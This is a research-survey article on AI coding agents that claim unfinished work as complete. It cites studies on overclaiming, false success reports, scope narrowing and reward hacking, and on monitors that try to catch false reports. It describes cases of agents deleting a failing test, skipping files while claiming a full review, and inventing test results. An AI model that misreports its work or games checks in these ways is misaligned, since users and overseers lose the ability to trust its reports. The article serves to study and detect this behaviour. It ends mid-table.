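# AI agents that work to their own plans, estimates and completion claims instead of the task

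## What does it mean for an agent to work to its own commitment instead of the task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands, and choosing each next step from the results. As it works, it may announce a plan, estimate how long the job will take, write a test that the result has to pass, and report that the job is done. People rely on what the agent says about its work because few people read every step. Sometimes an agent follows its plan exactly, or passes its own test, without finishing the task the user set. Researchers have no single name for this failure and have studied parts of it under several names.

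### How a coding agent works

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. The user types a request in ordinary English, and the harness, which is the software around the model, passes it to the model with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for a word across a project's files. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message or the harness ends the run. The harness also logs the tool calls, which provides evidence about the work that does not depend on the agent's own account.

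An agent's closing message may not match the state of the system. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For code, the usual check is a held-out test, which the agent neither wrote nor saw. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, uses such tests and counts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

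### Four kinds of commitment

A commitment here is a statement the agent makes about its own work. The four main kinds are plans, estimates, self-written tests and completion claims, and an agent can work to any of them instead of the task. It can tick off every step of a plan and stop, although the steps do not add up to what the user wanted. It can trim or pad the work to fit an estimate. It can edit the code until its own test passes, when the test covers only part of the requirement or checks the wrong thing. And it can treat unfinished work as finished because it has claimed that the task, or part of it, is done, so that later steps build on work that does not exist. A commitment that displaces the task in one of these ways is a self-set target.

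An agent can work to a test it wrote itself instead of the task. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined bugs that models failed to fix when instructed to write a test reproducing the bug first. In the cases they inspected, the models had written incorrect tests, then repeatedly patched the code and failed the test. Without those instructions, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug, though Liu and colleagues suspect that some had seen the solution in training.

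### Eight callers out of twelve

Suppose a user asks an agent to update every place in a program that calls a particular function. There are 12, but the agent's plan lists only 8. The agent updates those 8 correctly and reports that the job is complete. The other 4 break the next time someone runs them.

When an agent plans eight items and then makes eight edits, the plan may have caused it to stop at eight, or it might have stopped there anyway. The counterfactual test is to change the commitment, hold the task fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes with the commitment. If the agent would have made 12 edits had its plan listed 12 items, its behaviour followed the plan, but if it would still have made eight, something other than the plan made it stop there.

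This test is too weak to distinguish an agent that works to its plan instead of the task from one that made an honest mistake. Suppose the agent's search found only eight callers because the other four reach the function under another name. The plan is then the agent's best account of the task, so it is attempting the task itself when it updates those eight. Yet it would also update 12 if someone gave it a plan listing 12, because the longer plan would tell it where the missing callers are. A fair test would show the agent all 12 callers in both runs, for instance in the search results, and vary only which of them the plan lists. An agent that still stopped at eight under the short plan would have had the information it needed to see that the plan was incomplete.

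Even then, the two runs may differ in more than the plan's content. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares a model's internal state on the same sequence of actions with and without a plan in its history. It points out that adding a plan also makes the history longer and shifts everything after the plan to a later position. Isolating the effect of the content would require controls such as filler text of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases.

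*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the test. A model receives an input X, writes an intermediate structure M, such as a checklist, and then gives a decision Y. In each task, a fixed rule C determines the correct decision, C(M), from the structure. In one task, for example, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of weighted true-or-false items, and the score is the sum. The experimenters then replace M with an edited version M\*, leave X unchanged, and check whether the model's new decision equals C(M\*). Across 12 models, decisions often agreed with the model's own structure before the edit. On three of the four benchmarks, the share that agreed both before and after the edit was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. Agreement between a statement and what follows it is therefore poor evidence that the statement caused what followed.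 These experiments tested single decisions, not long runs with tools, but the method extends to agents. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and re-runs the agent from that point.

The nearest thing to the 12-caller experiment again comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran four models on the same bug reports under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. When the plan left out reproduction, two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, still did it sometimes, but less consistently than when they had no plan. They also fixed fewer bugs. Omitting the step thus suppressed work that these models would otherwise have done, and one suspects the same of the agent with eight callers. But here the plan came from the instructions, so the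 models may have been deferring to whoever wrote it rather than sticking to a plan of their own.

However, agents often don't follow the plans they declare. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models declare a plan, then gave them the plan as context without enforcing it. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 12% and 68% of runs carried out the declared steps in order. For plans of more than ten steps, the average never exceeded a third. An agent that departs from its plan partway through is not working to the plan instead of the task. Working to a self-set target therefore cannot be the general rule for agents, and each suspected case needs its own evidence.

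### Neighbouring failures

An agent may have other reasons for handling only eight of the 12 callers. The user may have told it to leave an old folder alone, and the other four callers may be in that folder. Eight is then the right number, and the agent's report only needs to mention the limit. But if the agent itself decides that the four are "follow-up work", that is scope narrowing, which means doing less than the user asked by redefining, postponing or dropping part of the task.

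In reward hacking, the agent works to the grader's target instead of its own commitment. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts and make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model hacks the reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, if the tests that score the run exercise only eight callers, an agent that updates just those eight because nothing else counts might do the same even if its plan listed 12. Reward seeking is broader and means acting on a belief about what the grader rewards, whether or not there is a flaw to exploit.

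A false report of completion is a lie only if the agent had registered at the time that four callers were unfinished. Its written reasoning occasionally settles whether it had, but often nothing does. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid this problem by defining overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, whatever its intent. In their file-review tasks, an agent that skipped files was not overclaiming if it admitted skipping them. They count failing to mention the skipped files as misleading, but keep it separate from explicitly claiming to have read everything. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) instead uses the term "false success" for a completion claim that the actual state of the system contradicts.

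Most published rates of false completion claims are based on these two measures, which can give different results in the example. Suppose the search found only eight callers and the agent reports that it has updated all of them. This is false success because the state of the program contradicts the report, but it is not overclaiming because nothing in the agent's own record does. If the search had listed all 12, the same report would also be overclaiming.

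More than one label can apply to the same run. For example, the agent might see all 12 callers, plan for the eight it calls the core ones, write a test for those eight, pass it, note in its reasoning that four remain, and report that every caller is up to date. That run contains scope narrowing, an overclaim and a false success, and the note makes it hard to deny that the agent lied. If a grader who read only the report gave it full marks, the run is plausibly reward hacking as well. Only the counterfactual test can show whether the plan was also a self-set target.

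### Why commit to anything?

Commitments are still useful. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of making each decision when it comes up. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to settle some questions early, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later conduct. Both reasons apply to software. A model that reconsidered its whole approach at every step would get little done. When several sessions share a job, a written plan keeps their work coordinated. Anthropic, for example, describes a harness in which one agent breaks a product specification into a task list and another implements the list one feature at a time, leaving files behind to carry the context forward. A plan also gives other people something to check before the work begins.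 In Liu and colleagues' experiments, all four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it.

A plan can do this only if the agent is somewhat reluctant to reconsider it. Bratman treats that reluctance as part of what an intention is. He accepts that it can therefore be reasonable to act on an earlier intention that one would have dropped on stopping to think, because stopping to think takes time and effort. But intentions are revocable, and sometimes reconsidering would change the plan and be worth the effort. The four missing callers are surely such a case, since the agent need only add four items to a list. Bratman also requires that people fill in their plans with sub-plans at least as extensive as they believe the end requires. An agent that sets out to update every caller, has 12 in front of it and plans for eight falls short of that standard. The agent was not wrong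 to make a plan, and making it too short at first was a small fault, but failing to revise it was a serious one.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned these ideas into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and an override mechanism reopens a plan when circumstances warrant it. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot sent to fix a computer display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one, then finds on arrival that the contrast is turned off. A good override makes Rosie drop the plan and turn the contrast up. An override that reacts to every surprise makes the agent "overly cautious", forever deliberating, while one that reacts too rarely makes it "overly bold", like the agent with eight callers. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design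 avoids both errors entirely, because guarding against one increases the risk of the other. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, use logic to address the same problem, defining how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it may drop a goal.

### Human precedents

People also fail to revise their commitments. The best-known example is escalation of commitment, which Staw (1976) introduced in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. It is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action when one is personally responsible for it. Later studies give the finding mixed support. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating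 Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. It would be rash to assume that language models have learned this tendency from human writing, and experimenters have begun to test them for it.

Attachment to a chosen goal may be a better parallel, since it can occur without any losses to recover. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and only then learned the costs. They tended to keep to their choice although they had invested nothing in it. The paper also discusses the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people start a game for the exercise or the company, but once it is under way they mainly want to win, and may play on when the game no longer serves either purpose. An audience seems to strengthen the attachment. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*,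 Cheng and colleagues found that when someone else was present, players of a simple navigation game held more firmly to a destination that had become the worse choice.

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Usually somebody else has set the measure. Company earnings forecasts are closer to the agent's case, because managers issue some of them themselves. Ron Kasznik, an accounting researcher, hypothesised that managers who publish a forecast then make accounting decisions that push reported earnings towards it, because they fear lawsuits and losing their reputation for accuracy.

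Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, comes close to running the counterfactual test on firms. Brokerage mergers change which analysts cover a company, which shifts the earnings forecast for reasons unrelated to the company's business. Reported earnings moved one-for-one with the forecast through accruals, the accounting entries that determine the period in which a company counts its income. But these forecasts came from outside analysts, and a manager who meets somebody else's number resembles a reward seeker more than an agent working to its own plan.

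## How often do coding agents report unfinished work as finished?

A completion claim is easier to check than a plan or an estimate because the log or the state of the system can show that it is false. Studies of benchmarks and developers' everyday sessions have reported rates of false completion claims from about 2% to about 80%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the studies counted and which denominators they used.

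### File reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues tested agents on long but feasible work using OverclaimBench, a suite of five scenarios in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. In one scenario, the agent judges whether a collection of 240 mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off, and in another, whether a payments service of 221 files is ready for release. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and ask it to report how it scoped its review. Every proprietary model in the study has a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) large enough to hold any one of the file sets, so those agents did not skip files for lack of room.

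The study covered 12 models. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if any line unique to it appeared in a tool call's output. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

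Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report from each incomplete run with the list of unread files. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs, didn't mention the unread files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in 19.6%. Counting both false claims and omissions, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

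In one extreme run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Agents could always have reported honestly, and some did. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had not read as the main gap in its review.

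The researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a payments function that checks the caller's permission only for the first account. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file and 76.8% in runs where it admitted a gap. The misses seem to come from skipped reading, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. A false claim of a complete review gives the user no reason to look again for the missed defects.

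Agents that read more were no more candid about what they still missed. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are helper agents working under its direction. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reviews still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because many more reviews were complete.

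These rates can't be generalised to ordinary work. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Failed tasks reported as successes

An agent can also do everything it reports and still be wrong about the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani compared agents' claims with the final state of the system in existing runs from two benchmarks. In one of them, AppWorld, agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and some finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Of 1,879 failed runs that ended with such a status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success" by the agent.

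That figure comes from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) and from two of the benchmark's four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because agents built that way always write "success" when they finish, whatever the model's own assessment. Advani also excluded runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, and including them would have lowered the rate.

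On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success more often when they failed easy tasks than when they failed hard ones. They wrote "success" in 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success on the easy tasks probably stopped too soon, since they had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

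Advani's other benchmark, tau2-bench, has newer models handle simulated customer-service requests. They failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 35.6% of those failures the agent's last message claimed that it had done what the customer wanted. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In these runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that its action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Such claims appeared in nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani treats the effect of this check as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks allowed it.

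More recent models still make such claims on harder work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that build on the agent's own earlier code. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairings of models and harnesses. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in every report the agent said it had verified every requirement. Many of these agents may have believed this, because their work had passed checks they ran themselves.

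Agents err much more often by claiming too much than by claiming too little. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents build or improve other agents and then report on the work. All nine final reports that made claims the record did not support said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If agents were just careless, one would expect some to undersell finished work too. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could be false. One of the nine also understated a result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but one had reached 36.

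### Reports in everyday use

Benchmark designers choose the tasks, and they often choose hard ones. Three studies of developers' own sessions give a better idea of ordinary use.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a model to extract each episode in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, then a second pass to discard episodes that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Inaccurate self-reporting, typically a premature claim of success or readiness, appeared in 22.58% of these episodes. The figure is a share of these episodes, not of all sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers missed or fixed without comment.

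Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, although episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message. The growing share is limited evidence of a worsening habit, because the rise was not statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions when the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes on the command line and 20.36% in code editors, and command-line sessions became a larger part of the data over time, so the changing mix may explain part of the trend.

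*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organization Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions. Some come from Transluce's own work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions whose developers opted in to logging. Instead of relying on developers to object, the study had Claude Opus 5 judge whether a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better tested than the transcript showed. Claude found such overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions but rated only 1.8% as severe. Severe cases either had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or were flagrant, as when an agent invented a test result. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it.

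The same judge found overselling in only 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions, and severe overselling in 0.1%. Since the method did not change, the difference must come from who was using the agents, which models they used and what they used them for.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took one report from each of 435 SWE-chat sessions and compared its claims with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. This is close to Transluce's 34.7%, which is some evidence that neither method is badly wrong. But both figures come from SWE-chat, and Tang and colleagues also drew 5,785 of their sessions from it. Nearly all the agents in SWE-chat run on Claude models, and its users are developers who chose to publish their logs.

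Yang and colleagues examined cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent conceded, to find out what false claims look like. They sorted 339 claims into eleven subtypes under four categories, with some claims falling under more than one.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Part of the work is missing (110); the feature fails under a condition it should handle (71); an intermediate result stands in for proof that the feature works (56) |
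| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong outcome of a check (21); wrong account of the agent's actions (13); wrong quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unproven cause (25); wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated what the agent had done, the error closest to the one OverclaimBench measures. In most of the others, the agent had done real work. In one session the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) that the user wanted to update still lacked the new work. In another session the agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.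 These cases fit poorly with the idea that agents invent their work. However, the sample may undercount invented work, because users will notice a broken feature sooner than a file that the agent never opened.

Sorting out a false completion report took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The times include the agent's responses and tool calls but not the time between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so users may have lost more time. But the follow-up often included finishing the missing work, which would have been necessary anyway. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though software that still didn't work would have annoyed them even if the agent had reported it accurately.

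### Can another model catch a false report?

Advani tested whether a second model can catch false reports of success, using three judges on 200 failed AppWorld runs. In half of the runs, the agent had written "success". Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure. The best judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37, which means it was usually more suspicious of the honest failures than of the false successes. Its score fell to 0.27 when the prompt explained that an agent cannot complete some tasks merely by reading data. Advani attributes these results to the judges treating long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of success.

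The AppWorld judges received only the sequence of calls, not a full transcript. On tau2-bench the judges received the whole conversation, but the best score rose only to 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included, so the agent's confident ending apparently made that judge worse. Simple classifiers that Advani trained on labelled runs did better, scoring 0.95 on AppWorld and 0.83 on tau2-bench. They detect patterns in the text or the calls and do not check what happened, and their performance dropped when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse.

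A newer model does much better when it has the agent's records and a specific claim to check. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the records behind it and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built FaithDetector, which has the same model pick out each checkable claim and compare it with the records, guided by the categories in the table above. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one report, the agent had described a list with "infinite scroll" when the code had a "Load more" button, and only FaithDetector flagged the error.

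These results don't contradict Advani's. The AppWorld and tau2-bench judges had to work out whether a whole task had succeeded, which is harder than checking a claim such as "all tests pass" against a record of the tests. FaithDetector's scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the human annotations it was scored against could contain the same mistakes.

### Why the figures run from 2% to 80%

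| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading account of which files the agent read | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (AppWorld) | "Success" written after a failure | 1,879 failed runs with a status | 75.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Step reported complete, no shortcoming named | Failed steps | 52% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
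| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (tau2-bench) | Claim to have done what the customer wanted | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes of pushback | 22.6% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The highest rates count only runs in which the agent fell short. On OverclaimBench, the misleading share is 80.4% among runs in which the agent did not open every file, but 54.6% across all 1,140 runs. On tau2-bench, the rate is 35.6% of failures but 6.2% of all runs, because the agents succeeded at most of the tasks. A model that rarely fails can therefore have a high rate among its failures and a low rate across all its runs.

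Transluce's 1.8% is the lowest figure because it counts only the more severe cases. With a lower severity threshold, the same judge and sessions produce a figure of 34.7%. Many of the milder cases matter little. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page behind the login screen. The link was probably there, and the user could easily check.

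The studies also count different things as errors. Yang and colleagues include mistaken technical explanations, which have little to do with whether the work is finished. Transluce counts a false claim only if the agent could easily have made an accurate one. Tang and colleagues count only errors that a developer complained about, while Smyth and colleagues can detect that an agent didn't read a file, even if no user would have noticed.

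Most of these rates are calculated only over failed work, but someone reading a completion report doesn't know whether the work failed. Zeng and colleagues also measured how often such reports are wrong. When an agent reported a step complete and named no shortcoming, the step failed the hidden check 57% of the time, with rates ranging from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. Those steps are multi-hour engineering jobs. For everyday work, the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues is probably the better guide, though it includes reports with a single minor error.

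### The deleted test

One session in the Transluce study shows an agent deciding to call its work complete. Its task was to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The program was losing its auto-commit feature, so tests that relied on it had to switch to manual commits. One of these tests, which covered resuming work from the current branch, was failing, and the agent deleted it.

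In the reasoning Zhang quotes, the agent then noted that the code compiled and passed an automatic check for common errors, and that it had removed one failing test but "most of the core functionality remains intact". It decided to write a brief summary and mark the task as complete. Its message to the user began with "Perfect!" and listed the work in numbered phases, each with a tick. Under Phase 4, "Integration Tests Converted", the agent listed 16 converted tests in the same file from which it had deleted the failing one. Under Transluce's rubric, a sentence about the deletion in that message would have been enough to account for the missing test.

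The agent had just written down the deletion, so it had that information when it left the deletion out. The reason for the omission is less clear. The numbered phases look like a plan, and the agent may have left the deletion out so that it could mark the test phase as complete. It may equally have judged one test too minor to mention, or training may have taught it to present its work in the best light. Rerunning the session with a different plan would help test whether the plan caused the omission. For example, the fourth phase could be to convert the tests and list any that could not be converted.

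None of the studies above included an experiment of that kind. They show that agents often report unfinished work as finished, but not that an earlier commitment led them to leave it unfinished. A false claim in an agent's last message comes too late to have caused the omission, but a plan made at the start could have caused it. For example, an agent that opened 41 of 100 files and falsely claimed to have read them all may have planned to read only those 41, or it may have planned to read all 100 and given up.

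## Do agents' reports describe the plan or the work?

The agent that deleted a failing test wrote its report in phases that look like a plan. If agents often do this, a user who reads the final message may mistake what the agent planned for what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for this pattern in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They found that reports drift towards the plan when the work departs from it, but the way they measured this could itself produce part of the result.

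### Three records of each session

A session can leave three records: the log of tool calls, a stated plan and a report. The stated plan is everything the agent said it would do, in prose ("I'll read the config") or in a task-list tool. The report is the agent's last message to the user.

Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each record into a sequence of action types. The six types are READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something remote), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and subagents) and OTHER. Fixed rules assign a type to each tool call. For plans and reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 lists the separate intentions and claims, and the wording of each then determines its type.

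This loses a lot of detail. If an agent plans to edit one file but edits a different one, this measure counts no divergence from the plan, because both edits are WRITE. The records also cover different amounts of work, since the log spans the whole session, while the last message may be about only the last of several requests.

### Divergence, omission and repair

Two of the three measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Write P for the plan, L for the log, R for the report, and |P| for the number of items in P. Then:

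Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (actions in L that at least one claim in R refers to) / |L|

Repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 when it contains none of them. The repair index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). It reads the file, edits it twice and stops (READ, WRITE, WRITE), but reports that it did everything in the plan (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). The plan and the log of its actions share READ, WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report matches all three steps of the plan but only two of the log, so the repair index is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. The index is positive because the agent reported a planned test run that it never made.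 Omission is also 1/3, since the report doesn't mention the second edit.

The index can be positive even when every claim is true. If an agent plans to read and then write, but writes first and reports the steps in the planned order, the index is +1/2 even though it did both.

### What the sessions showed

On average, agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven (an omission score of 0.906). Some omission is expected, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A model that tried to reconstruct the log's action types from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

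Agents also routinely departed from their plans. Across the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, average divergence was 0.357, and agents left an average of 27.7% of their planned steps undone. This did not seem to matter much for the result, as divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

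The repair index is positive when an agent's report resembles its plan more than its work. It could be calculated for the 2,327 sessions that had records of all three. Most reports did not resemble the plan more than the work, as only 38.7% of sessions had a positive index. The median was 0 and the mean was 0.105. But the index rose as the work diverged from the plan, with a rise of 0.771 from no divergence to complete divergence (95% confidence interval 0.648 to 0.895) and a rank correlation of 0.548. The median index was negative in sessions where the agent carried out its whole plan in order and positive in those where divergence was highest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that agents that abandon their plans tend to describe their work as closer to the plan than it was.

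### How much of the correlation is built in?

Some of it must be. When divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The repair index therefore cannot be positive. More generally, each planned step missing from the log can add at most one match that the report shares with the plan and not with the log, which gives a ceiling:

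Repair index ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

The index cannot exceed zero when an agent follows its plan, and its maximum rises as the work diverges from the plan. The negative median among agents that followed their plans is therefore weak evidence that they reported faithfully.

A log that is longer than the plan can by itself create a correlation between divergence and the index, though a ceiling need not. Suppose there are only two action types, READ and WRITE. The plan has one step, the log has two and the report has one, and a separate coin toss picks the type of each step. If the log includes the planned type, divergence is 0 and the index averages −1/3. Otherwise, divergence is 1 and the index averages 0. The index therefore rises with divergence even though the report is unrelated to both the plan and the log.

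Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of all three sequences, and the estimate fell only from 0.771 to 0.731. But controlling for length would not remove the effect in the coin-toss example either, because the lengths there never vary.

Coin tosses don't fully explain the result, because the real index turned positive at high divergence instead of just returning to zero. Another possible explanation is that most plans and most reports mention editing and testing, whatever happened in the session. A typical report would then look more like a typical plan than like an unusual log. One could check this by pairing each session's plan and log with a report from another session and recalculating. If the slope stayed near 0.77, the drift would have little to do with the agent's own plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report no such check, so the drift is plausible but its size is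 unknown.

The result also depends on the formula. An alternative index, which divides by the combined length of the two sequences, was positive for 73.1% of sessions, but mainly because it lowers the score of any comparison with a long log.

### The claim checker that failed

Testing whether reports that drift towards the plan contain more false claims requires a reliable way to check claims against the log. When a claim named a file or command, simple rules searched the log for it. A model judged most of the other claims.

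To test that model, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model and the human coder agreed on 56% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found support for 66 of the claims and the human coder for 36. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model found support for the agent's claim and the human coder did not.

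They therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3% of claims that the model marked as unsupported. The study cannot show how often reports are false or whether agents make more false claims after abandoning a plan. Other studies of the same sessions give better measurements of how often reports are false. The failure affects the other results less. A lenient checker counts too many actions as mentioned in the reports, which would make omission look less common than it is. The repair index doesn't use the verdicts.

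The repair index depends on extracting plans correctly, and that step scored 0.814 on its test, above the threshold of 0.75 set beforehand. The researchers report no equivalent test for extracting claims from reports. It is also uncertain what counts as the plan. In the 535 sessions with both a task list and a prose plan, the two matched poorly (0.275 on the same scale), partly because agents tend to write the list early and the prose after reading the code.

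Some of the hand-checked claims look just like the worked example. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only run text searches through the test files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't say whether it had planned to run the tests, so the claim may not have come from a plan.

### Do agents follow their plans, and does it help?

Even a solid correlation would be evidence only about how agents describe their work. An agent can depart from its plan for good reasons, do the job well and then write it up as if it had followed the plan. In that case, the plan has affected the report but not the work. An agent whose plan does limit its work might plan eight edits, make those eight and stop. Its divergence would be 0, so the repair index couldn't be positive and the measure would miss the problem. Testing whether plans distort the work itself requires studies of what agents do after planning.

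Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans. Their figures are uncertain, because the automatic check behind them agreed only modestly with human judges on the one benchmark where they tested it, and the judges agreed only modestly with each other. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which has a model score how well agents keep to their plans, describes an agent that submitted its final answer before completing the investigation it had planned. Agents don't reliably follow users' standing instructions either. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), agents' code changes complied with 59.8% of the written project instructions on average.

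Agents that follow their plan more closely sometimes get better results. Oota and colleagues compared agents that had no plan, agents that could see their plan, and agents whose harness enforced the type of plan they had chosen. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that each group fixed.

| Model | No plan | Plan in view | Plan type enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
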